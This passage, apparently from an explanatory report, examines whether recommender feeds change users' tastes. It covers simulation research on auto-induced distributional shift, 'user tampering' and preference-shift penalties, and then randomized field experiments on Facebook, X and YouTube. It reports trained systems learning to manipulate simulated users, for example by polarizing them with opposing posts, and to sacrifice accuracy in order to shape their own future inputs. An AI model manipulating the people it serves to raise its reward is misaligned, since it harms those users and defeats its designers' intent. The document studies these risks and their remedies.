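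### Calm posts and outrage

In an invented example, a feed chooses between calm posts and outraged ones. The user always clicks on half the calm posts she sees. At first she clicks on 40 per cent of outraged posts, but each one she sees raises that rate by 5 percentage points, up to a limit of 80 per cent. The table gives the total clicks the feed can expect.

| Posts shown | Always calm | Always outrage |
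|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 14.2 |

A myopic feed, which maximizes only the next click, shows a calm post because its click rate is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for outrage. Calm posts don't change the user's tastes, so these rates stay the same and the feed never starts showing outrage. A feed that maximizes total clicks over 20 posts shows outrage from the beginning, even though this lowers the click rate on the first two posts. If the feed runs indefinitely and discounts later clicks, always showing outrage is better at any discount factor above about 0.68.

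The long-horizon feed's 4.2 extra clicks come entirely from the change in the user. With her original tastes, 20 outraged posts would have brought only 8 clicks.

A myopic feed can reach the same result by accident. If it happens to show her three outraged posts while exploring, her click rate for outrage reaches 55 per cent, and a feed that tracks the current rate will show her outrage from then on.

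An outer loop, such as an A/B test, can also select for changing the user, as it did with the serials. Suppose a test compares two myopic versions, and a bug makes one of them show outrage. After four posts per user, that version is behind, with 1.9 clicks to the other's 2.0, but after 20 posts it is ahead.

### Incentives that stay hidden until training changes

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how changes to a training method can produce this kind of behaviour. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own outputs. A feed can cause one by changing what its users like or who its users are. For example, a site full of inflammatory articles may drive away moderate readers and keep the ones whose clicks are easier to predict.

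Such shifts are not always bad. A system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose. Krueger and colleagues therefore focus on whether a system has an incentive to cause a shift that its designers don't want. They distinguish three conditions:

- An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the system's score.
- It is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden.
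- It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

In the outrage example, the incentive exists over 20 posts, but it is hidden from a myopic feed that doesn't explore. Training a feed over a long horizon can reveal the incentive, though the feed may still not learn to act on it if the effect is too hard to learn or if better predictions raise the score more easily. Krueger and colleagues worry about engineers who rely on an incentive staying hidden without knowing that it exists. A seemingly harmless change to the training method could then reveal it, even if the reward stays the same.

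### A game against one's own last move

Krueger and colleagues built tests to detect revealed incentives, making them so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive it could find. One is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The table shows the agent's reward in each round.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
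|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting earns it half a point more in the current round than cooperating, but lowers its reward in the next round by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperating is like showing the first outraged post, because it gives up some reward now to get more later. The designers want a myopic agent, so the agent passes the test if it mostly defects.

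Agents trained with REINFORCE and a discount factor of zero almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. This is like a company keeping the winners of its A/B tests, except that it's automatic. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each still learned only from its immediate reward.

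One reason is that selection covers a longer period than each agent's own learning. An agent that has cooperated throughout an interval earns 0 in the last round, and one that has defected throughout earns −0.5. Population-based training therefore copies the cooperator, even though it compares agents only on the last round.

Cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every round, so a longer period can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a correlation between rounds also contributes. An agent cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to have a higher reward, and selection favours its current policy. To separate the two explanations, they tried a different outer loop that optimized the total reward over a set number of rounds. It produced cooperation only when it covered more than one round, which supports the explanation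 based on a longer period.

They tested the correlation with Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate, using a discount factor of zero and no outer loop. If both previous moves were equally common, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But an agent that repeats its preferred move mostly receives the reward for defecting after defecting (−0.5) or cooperating after cooperating (0). This can bring the two estimates close together, and the agent may then keep cooperating.

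In three of the five runs in the paper's main results, the agent cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. In a larger set, it failed to learn to defect in 10 of 30 runs. It failed only when Krueger and colleagues started it with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous move to cooperation. The experiment shows that a zero discount factor doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives no reason to think such failures are common.

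Another test is closer to an ordinary feed because the system only makes predictions. It predicts two random numbers, and the best prediction for each is zero. If it predicts a value above 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round. Models trained without an outer loop predicted both numbers correctly, but population-based training often led them to get one wrong so that the other became easier to predict.

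### A simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article always made them more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. A small neural network learned to predict what each type of user would click on. The researchers trained 20 of these networks at a time, with and without population-based training, which selected for accurate predictions.

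Selection made the networks accurate sooner. It also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and interests changed more overall. More accurate recommenders may cause more change simply because they show people their favourite topics more often, so Krueger and colleagues compared networks at the same level of accuracy. Selection produced more change than ordinary training only above 60 per cent accuracy, and produced less below that level. They conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can respond to the incentive, so a test on a weak model could miss it.

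The proposed remedy is context swapping, in which several learners train in separate copies of the environment and move to a different copy after each step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its current environment, the next learner there gets the benefit. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exceptions were small populations with very frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

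Context swapping didn't work in the news simulation. The copies start with identical users, but different recommenders change the users' tastes in different ways, so what a network learns in one copy may be wrong in the next. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) repeated the experiment and found that swapping slowed the change in tastes at first because it slowed learning. Later, swapping made the networks more accurate, and tastes changed more.

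A company could do something similar by giving every user a randomly chosen version of the feed each day. This would stop any version from benefiting from tastes it had created, but it would also stop versions from being penalised for driving users away. Google could detect that poor adverts made people less willing to click only because it kept the same users in the same group for months, and daily swapping would have hidden this effect.

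### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, examined recommenders that optimize over a long horizon directly, without an outer loop. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates users' opinions as part of a policy to maximize long-term engagement. They describe it as a causal path in which a recommendation changes the user's preferences, the new preferences change the user's later clicks, and the recommender is rewarded for those clicks.

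A system can learn to tamper with users' preferences if it can affect them and would get more reward by doing so. To test whether a trained system does this, Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine repeating the same training in a world where recommendations have no effect on preferences. If the system trained in that world would make a different recommendation in at least one situation, the original system exploits tampering.

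This definition also covers systems that only react to a change. In the outrage example, a myopic feed that has already shown nine outraged posts will show a tenth, because the user now clicks on 80 per cent of such posts. If her tastes had been fixed, the same training would have led the feed to show a calm post instead. Showing the tenth outraged post therefore counts as exploitation under this definition, even though the feed's training never rewarded it for changing her.

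Other researchers had proposed ways to stop an agent from interfering with its own reward function, but Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of these don't apply to feeds. A feed that tampers with its user changes part of its environment, while its reward function still just counts clicks. One proposal that might carry over is to model the user's preferences once and reward the feed for what the model predicts she would click on. But if she becomes interested in politics on her own, the feed will keep using the outdated model.

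To test whether a system would exploit tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that makes 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance for each of the others. Each right-wing post she sees raises her chance of clicking on left-wing posts, to a maximum of 75 per cent. Right-wing users react the same way to left-wing posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this effect from studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarized.

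A feed trained with Q-learning learned a three-phase strategy. It began by showing centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's politics. In roughly the second quarter of the session, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing posts, although they rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrist posts to centrists, whose tastes it couldn't change. The strategy also worked on kinds of users it hadn't been trained on.

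The polarizing phase comes early because the recommender needs enough later posts to make up for the clicks it loses at first. Suppose seeing one right-wing post raises a strongly left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 40 to 42 per cent. Showing it instead of a left-wing post loses 0.3 clicks on average, and each later left-wing post gains 0.02. The swap therefore increases total clicks only if more than 15 posts remain.

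A much simpler policy earned about as much reward. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the one that had brought the most clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the manipulative strategy even though a less harmful one was nearly as good. But it also suggests that tampering added little reward, and on a real platform, with far more noise, the difference might be too small to affect training. The simple policy also benefited from some polarization, since its random choices included posts from the opposing side.

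Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, considers a more direct danger, in which the operator manipulates users deliberately rather than as a side effect of maximizing clicks. He gave simulated recommenders rewards designed to encourage shifts in users' political beliefs. He doesn't claim to prove that this happens now, or even that current technology makes it possible.

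### Forecasting and penalizing preference shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that companies forecast how a new recommender will change users before the companies launch it. They calculate an item's value to a user by multiplying two lists of numbers, much as X matches users with posts. Users are more likely to choose items they value, but their choices are partly random.

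The company trains a neural network on records of what users saw and what they chose. The network estimates each user's current preferences and uses them to predict her next choice. To test a new recommender, the company simulates a user's choice, adds it to her history, estimates her preferences again, and repeats. This forecasts how her preferences would change under the new system without exposing anyone to it.

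The company still has to decide which changes to avoid. Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts" as changes that they trust not to be especially harmful, and treat large departures from them as warning signs. In one version, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, which they call "natural preference shifts", the preferences develop as they would under a recommender that picks items at random.

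They measure the distance from a safe shift with

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·sₜ]

where xₜ is the item the user chooses at step t, uₜ is her preferences under the new recommender, and sₜ is her preferences under the safe shift. E stands for the average over possible outcomes. The formula asks how much more she values her choices than she would have if her preferences had developed safely. In the outrage example, 20 outraged posts bring 14.2 clicks with her new tastes and 8 with her original ones, so D is 6.2.

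Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences adapted to what they expected to see. The table shows the total value of the users' choices over ten steps, judged by three sets of preferences. The penalized versions of the recommender were trained to increase all three totals, weighted equally.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
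|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its recommendations had no value by users' original standards. It had moved most users' preferences into one small region. The myopic recommender moved them towards the same region, but less strongly. Its distance from users' original preferences was 3.72, about half the long-horizon recommender's 7.57.

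Penalizing the long-horizon recommender almost eliminated this effect. It also reduced engagement by 30 per cent compared with the unpenalized version, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. Engagement was 7.5 per cent below the myopic recommender's, a smaller gap that a company might find more acceptable.

These figures come from training and testing with full knowledge of how the simulated users changed, whereas a company would have to rely on its forecasts. When Carroll and colleagues trained and judged recommenders with the forecasting network, the network correctly ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one. But it underestimated the harm, giving the unpenalized recommender a combined score of 7.17, more than twice the true score of 3.36.

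### Why a short horizon is only a partial remedy

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* why researchers disagree about whether myopia makes systems safer. A longer horizon allows more kinds of influence, because some take many steps. It also gives the system more time to recover the reward it gives up at the start, as in the outrage example. For a simple case with two possible sets of preferences, they prove that training over a long enough horizon always rewards influence if the changed user brings more reward per step on average than any policy could get without changing her.

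A longer horizon can also discourage some harmful influence. A myopic system would choose clickbait, while a system with a longer horizon would learn to avoid it because it erodes users' trust. This was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. Shortening the horizon therefore prevents some kinds of harmful influence and encourages others.

### Preference change by assumption

All these demonstrations are simulations, and the researchers built preference change into the simulated users. In Krueger and colleagues' news feed, every article makes readers more interested in its topic. Kasirzadeh and Evans's users become more polarized whenever they see an opposing post. In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation, users' choices are less random in some regions of preference space, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving users there. The simulation therefore assumes something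 close to Russell's idea that predictable users are more profitable. Carroll and colleagues also say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate.

The simulations therefore show what training can do if people change in these ways, but field experiments are needed to test whether they do. The simulations also make the changes easy for a system to learn, since a large shift happens within tens or hundreds of steps and little else happens at the same time. On a real platform, a slow shift would be much harder for the system to detect, and YouTube's reinforcement learner counted only reward from the next few hours.

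The learning methods also differ from those in large commercial feeds. Kasirzadeh and Evans criticize Krueger and colleagues for using population-based training with small networks instead of modern deep reinforcement learning. But Kasirzadeh and Evans themselves use a basic form of Q-learning, because it provably converges towards the best policy. Q-learning is therefore a good test of whether tampering increases reward in the simulation, but a poor guide to whether a company's system would learn to tamper.

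### Which changes would have happened anyway

Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper calls a change in users' preferences "safe" if it would also happen under a random feed, which seems arbitrary. Ideally, they would compare a recommender's effect with how preferences would develop if users could see everything available and had full control over what they watched, but nobody can collect that data.

The outrage example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose we use a feed that alternates between calm and outraged posts in place of a random one. The alternating feed also gives the user a taste for outrage, but more slowly.

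| Tastes used to judge the 20 posts | Always calm | Always outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 10 | 14.2 |
| Original tastes | 10 | 8 |
| Tastes under the alternating feed | 10 | 12.4 |
| Total | 30 | 34.6 |

With equal weights, outrage scores higher even under the penalized objective. The original tastes would need more than 3.3 times the weight of each of the others to reverse this. The result also depends on which posts are available. If nine in ten posts expressed outrage, a random feed would create a taste for it almost as quickly as a feed that showed only outrage. Creators adapt to ranking, so earlier recommenders may have influenced what a random feed now shows.

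Farquhar and colleagues try to avoid deciding which preferences are good. They call a part of the world, such as political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to harm through deliberate action. Their remedy is a path-specific objective, which credits an action only for effects on reward that don't pass through the delicate part.

In the outrage example, the feed would get credit for the clicks on an outraged post but not for later clicks that came from a stronger taste for outrage. It would compare 0.4 with 0.5 and choose the calm post. It could still plan ahead. If it showed someone the first part of a serial, it could get credit for her coming back to see how the story ended, but not for giving her a new taste for serials. To use this method, engineers would have to separate the two effects, and they can't do that with click data alone.

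Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short route is worth 10 points and the long route is worth 1, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective gets no credit for clearing the way, so it takes the long route unless the person falls in for some other reason. A feed trained this way would adapt to changes in a user's tastes with no incentive to cause them, whereas a penalty for any change could give it an incentive to prevent them.

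To use a path-specific objective, engineers still have to specify a baseline for how the delicate part, here users' tastes, would develop without the agent's influence. They can simulate a default policy such as random recommendations, write a rule for how tastes normally change, or assume that tastes stay the same. In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, all three options slowed the change in users' interests by similar amounts, with little loss of accuracy. As intended, the mix of users still changed about as fast as before.

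But interests still changed, somewhat even under completely random recommendations. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its accidental effects are unlikely to be harmful. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability, and their simulated users don't meet it. Some real users might not either, for instance if the posts they find most interesting also radicalize them. Experiments alone can isolate the influence that passes through preferences only over a single step, so engineers need a simulation or further assumptions to measure it over more steps.

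In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues ask whether any objective can handle changing preferences. They compare eight, and each has a serious flaw.

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Rewards changing her into someone easier to satisfy |
| The user at the end | Ignores any objections she had before she changed |
| The user at the start | Can lock her into views she would have outgrown |
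| The user as she would have been without the system | Can't credit the system for helping her improve on that |
| The user at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often leaves the system unable to do anything |
| The user now, for the next step only | Can still reward influence such as clickbait |
| One version of the user chosen as the right one | Somebody has to make that choice |
| Every version she could become, all of whom must do at least as well as without the system | Often permits only inaction |

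Judging an assistant by the user's starting preferences can even push her away from them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and remain one, however unhappy he is.

Carroll and colleagues also argue that the mathematics can't always identify the right objective. In their example, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, a change he objects to beforehand but would approve of afterwards. The same numbers could represent a change that most people would welcome, such as therapy that a patient resists at first and is later glad of. A feed that records only approval can't distinguish the two cases. The researchers are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this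 problem.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further and question whether people have an untouched set of preferences to protect. Drawing on psychology and economics, they argue that people partly form their preferences by acting, using tools and answering questions. For example, people are more willing to accept a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. On this view, any feed influences what people want, even a chronological or random one, and a survey about their preferences may too.

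Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to regulate how preferences develop instead of trying to leave them alone. Among other conditions, people should endorse the changes on reflection, and limits should protect users from manipulation. These conditions would allow a language tutor to give a student a taste for foreign novels. They are harder to apply to the user who has come to enjoy outrage. She may sincerely endorse her new taste, but the feed may have influenced that judgement too.

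## What field experiments show about feeds changing people

Testing whether feeds change real people requires assigning feeds at random and comparing what people later think and do. Several teams have done this on Facebook, Instagram, X and a replica of YouTube. Most measured political attitudes, so their results test Russell's prediction about extremism more directly than his underlying claim that feeds change what people like.

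### Turning the ranked feed off and on

The 2020 experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram, which reduced people's use of both platforms, also measured their political attitudes. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, ran it around the American presidential election with a random group of consenting users. Guess and colleagues found that these users saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. Other experiments in the same collaboration with Meta reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources, and political attitudes stayed the same in those too, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

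Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that after the election, while the experiment was running, Facebook made a series of emergency changes to its ranker to limit false claims about voter fraud. They argue that the original paper's conclusions didn't account for these changes. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, says the changes gave more weight to reliable news and that Meta reversed them in March 2021.

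This criticism mainly concerns misinformation. People with the ranked feed saw less untrustworthy content than people with the chronological feed, which could suggest that Facebook's ranker normally filters it out, but the emergency changes may explain much of that difference. The changes matter less directly for the result on attitudes. However, Facebook had made the ranker milder for part of the study, so the experiment may have underestimated the ordinary ranker's effect.

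*Science* published the criticism with a reply from the original researchers and an editorial, Courthouse News reports. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them widely. Meta said it had made the changes clear to the researchers at the time. Bagchi's team also raised a more general problem, according to a University College Dublin summary. A company could make its feed look better during a study, because it can learn what researchers will measure from the plans they register in advance and doesn't have to announce changes to its ranker. The critics don't claim that Meta did this.

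Dependence on the company remains a problem in newer work. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, notes that 12 of the Meta-backed study's 30 authors were current or former Meta employees and that every measurement came from Meta's own systems. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text. But the intervention they tested is no longer possible in the United States, where Meta ended third-party fact-checking in April 2025.

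Another possible reason why turning off the ranker had no effect on attitudes is that participants had already used a ranked feed, perhaps for years, and any influence it had on them might have persisted. To test this, researchers also need people who start without the ranker. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found such people on X, which let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed.

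In the summer of 2023, researchers working without X's cooperation paid American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had used the ranked feed before the study and the rest had used the chronological one. The study therefore contained two experiments, one that switched the ranker on and one that switched it off. The table compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

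| Difference in percentage points | Ranker switched on | Ranker switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Puts issues that matter to Republicans first | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the differences in the first column are statistically significant. Switching the ranker on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). It did not affect which party people identified with or their affective polarization (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other).

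A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in the two feeds of each participant who agreed to install it. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the ranked feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one. The ranked feed had fewer posts from news organizations (11.3 per cent, compared with 26.7 per cent) and more from political activists. People who had just moved to the ranked feed also began to follow more accounts run by conservative activists.

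These new follows would still affect what people saw if they turned the ranker off. Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds of people who had moved to the ranked feed with those of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Posts from conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common in the first group's feeds. This could explain why switching the ranker off had so little effect, since people kept following the accounts it had helped them find. It could also help explain the result from Facebook and Instagram.

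However, nobody turned the ranker on for a group, turned it off and then measured their opinions months later. Gauthier and colleagues instead infer that the effects persisted from the accounts people followed. People in the two starting groups had also chosen their own feeds. The results held up after adjustments for age, education and other known differences, but people who prefer a chronological feed might still react differently to a ranked one for reasons no survey recorded.

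The effects also came mostly from Republicans and Independents, and they may depend on the platform, the year and X's owner, Elon Musk. These results don't match Russell's account very well, because he expected feeds to push people towards whichever extreme they were nearer, and X's feed moved people in one direction without increasing polarization. The experiment is good evidence that a feed can influence opinions, but it doesn't support his explanation that feeds change opinions to make users predictable.

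### Changing what the feed contains

Replacing an entire feed changes many things at once, including the number of news articles, jokes and angry posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski et al., 2024) changed only the amount of political hostility. A browser extension sent each participant's ranked X feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight signs of hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these signs counted as hostile.

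The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the researchers altered the feeds for the last seven. In one part, they moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a random group. In the other, they added hostile posts that matched the participants' politics. The table compares each group with people whose feeds stayed the same. Warmth, anger and sadness are on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
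|---|---|---|
| Participants, including comparison group | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi's team compares the changes in warmth to about three years of the average US trend. The estimates for warmth are imprecise, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 points for the first group and −0.17 to −4.79 points for the second. The changes in mood had disappeared by the final survey.

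Participants saw about 158 posts a day, roughly a tenth of them hostile. By these averages, the first group saw about 15 fewer hostile posts a day and the second about four more, yet warmth changed by almost the same amount in both groups. Four posts are unlikely to have as much effect as 15, and the intervals are wide enough that the true effects could be proportional to the number of posts.

Outside experts quoted by Science Media Centre Spain pointed out that the experiment took place at the height of an election campaign, among people whose feeds were already full of politics. It also measured only short-term effects. In the longer Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the rankers reduced the gap in warmth between the parties by 1.5 points over six months, so there is no sign that effects of this kind grow steadily with time. However, the two experiments changed feeds in different ways, and people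 in the longer one could still scroll unaltered feeds on their phones.

Both experiments show that hostile posts can make people dislike the other party. But researchers decided which posts to promote, so the experiments don't measure how much X's own ranker contributes to that dislike.

The content of recommendations made less difference in experiments with political videos. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. They recruited 8,883 Americans across four studies. In the first three, participants watched a starting video and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four. A random half got balanced lists, with two videos from each side. The others got lists in which three of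 the four videos took the same side as the one they had just watched.

Compared with balanced lists, the slanted lists raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12. If everybody had picked at random, the slanted lists would still have shifted their choices by about 12 points, so the difference between the lists is enough to explain what people watched, without any change in taste.

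Liu and colleagues measured opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Average opinion would move by 0.04 if 16 per cent of people moved one step in the same direction on every five-point question. The studies were large enough to detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04, but nearly all the effects of slanted recommendations were too small to distinguish from zero. The two exceptions were in the third study, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who started with a conservative video by 0.05.

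The fourth study tested the idea that recommendations lead people down a "rabbit hole" of increasingly extreme videos. Participants watched either a sequence that became more extreme or one that stayed at the same level, and the two groups' opinions did not differ afterwards. Moderates' opinions did depend on which side the videos took, so the questions could detect persuasion. The researchers had to build the extreme sequences by hand because YouTube's real recommendations led from extreme videos to slightly more moderate ones.

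The average session lasted 23 minutes. That is long for a persuasion experiment (the median exposure in comparable studies from the same journal was 101 seconds) but very short compared with years of using YouTube. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from longer use or on a small, susceptible group. The recommendations also weren't personalized to each viewer's history. They cite an experiment on YouTube itself, by Haroon and others, in which nudges led more than 2,000 frequent users to watch more balanced news, also without a detectable change in attitudes.

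### Separating choice from recommendation

Someone who watches partisan videos on YouTube may have been led to them by the recommender or may have been looking for them. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) tried to separate the two using the real viewing histories of people in an American panel. For each history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had identical evidence about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three followed recommendations, one taking the top video in the sidebar, another a random sidebar video and the third a random video from the home page.

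The researchers then calculated

user preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

A positive result means the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied. Among 125 people, most selected because they watched far-right videos, the result was positive for all three kinds of recommendation. It was larger for people who had watched more far-right videos and small for centrists. A separate test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

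In a second experiment, bots with far-right histories switched to mainstream videos. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 mainstream ones, though a few remained on the home page after 90. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences and that the recommender, if anything, has a moderating effect.

This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube in 2023 pushed everybody towards extreme videos. But the method takes the user's tastes as given, and it can't show whether a recommender changes them, because bots have no tastes to change. Suppose a recommender spent three years giving a user a taste for outrage. Eight in ten of the videos she now chooses are outraged, compared with six in ten of those it recommends. By the audit's measure, the recommender would be moderating her viewing, even though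 she would never have wanted these videos without it.

The results also apply only to desktop viewing after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm. YouTube claimed that the changes reduced the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 per cent. The bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and YouTube's recommendations might differ for a person watching at normal speed.

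Audits disagree on which way YouTube leans politically. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* reached the conclusion in its title using 360 bots in six political groups. A study by Brown and others, cited by Liu and colleagues, had real people log in to their own accounts and click on recommendations according to fixed rules, and found a centre-right bias for all users. Results can depend on how researchers score a video's politics and whose behaviour they use, so a single audit is weak evidence about the recommender as a whole.

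### Tastes and habits

Measuring a change in taste is harder than measuring a change in opinion, because a feed also changes what people can choose from. In its research on adverts, Google dealt with this by showing both groups the same adverts at the end. The experiments on X and the YouTube replica did not end with such a test.

Allcott and colleagues paid people to cut their social media use temporarily and showed that this can weaken the habit. But the payments reduced all use of the apps, so the result doesn't show what ranking contributes to the habit.

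Spotify's experiment tested personalized suggestions, but it couldn't show whether people developed a new taste for podcasts or just discovered ones they would always have liked. The new follows on X are ambiguous in the same way. Someone who starts following a conservative activist may have become more conservative, or may have already held the same views and just discovered the account.

Researchers could separate discovery from a change in taste by asking people to choose between things they already know. Before the experiment, each user might choose between two familiar series, one calm and one full of outrage. After six months with different feeds, they would choose between the same two again. If people with one feed switched to the outrage-filled one more often than people with the other feed, discovery couldn't explain the difference, because they already knew both series.

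Most political experiments can't substitute for such a test. Someone who used to watch documentaries and now prefers celebrity gossip may feel exactly as she did about Democrats and Republicans, so a survey of polarization would not detect this large change in her taste. None of these experiments measured whether people had become easier to predict, which is the change that matters in Russell's argument.

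Gauthier and colleagues would have found no political effect in their experiment on X if they had measured only partisanship and affective polarization. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions about current issues may change faster than deeper political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

### What short trials miss

Suppose a feed will eventually change some taste by 0.2 standard deviations, with half of the remaining change happening each year. A trial can detect only the change that has happened by the time the trial ends. A simple comparison needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations.

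| Length of trial | Change so far, in standard deviations | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.003 | 2.3 million |
| Seven weeks | 0.018 | 51,000 |
| Three months | 0.032 | 16,000 |
| One year | 0.1 | 1,600 |

Researchers need fewer people if they adjust for answers given before the trial, but a week would still be far too short. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, about 1,200 people started on the chronological feed, roughly 600 in each group. The experiment could detect an effect of 0.12 that appeared within seven weeks, but it would almost certainly miss slow changes like those in the table. Pandora's 21-month experiment with adverts showed that slow effects do occur.

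Short trials can also exaggerate effects. The anger in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment appeared while people were reading but did not show in the final survey. If they had measured mood only inside the feed, they might have reported a lasting emotional effect.

A small average effect can also include a large effect on a few people. If recommendations moved one viewer in a hundred halfway across Liu and colleagues' opinion scale, the average would move by only 0.005, well below what their studies could detect. Paul's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* reports that about 247 million Americans regularly use YouTube, and one in a hundred of them would be about 2.5 million people. The researchers in that article make the same point about small amounts of amplification across so many users and over time. A small average effect can therefore coexist with serious harm to some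 people, though this doesn't show that the harm occurs.

Even longer and larger trials would miss changes that reach everybody. A person with a chronological feed still reads posts by people who use the ranked one, and hears about politics from journalists and candidates who have learned what ranks well. If ranking has made all of them angrier, both groups see angrier posts, and comparing the groups won't reveal the effect. The parties that told Facebook they had become more negative after 2018 would have reached users with either feed.

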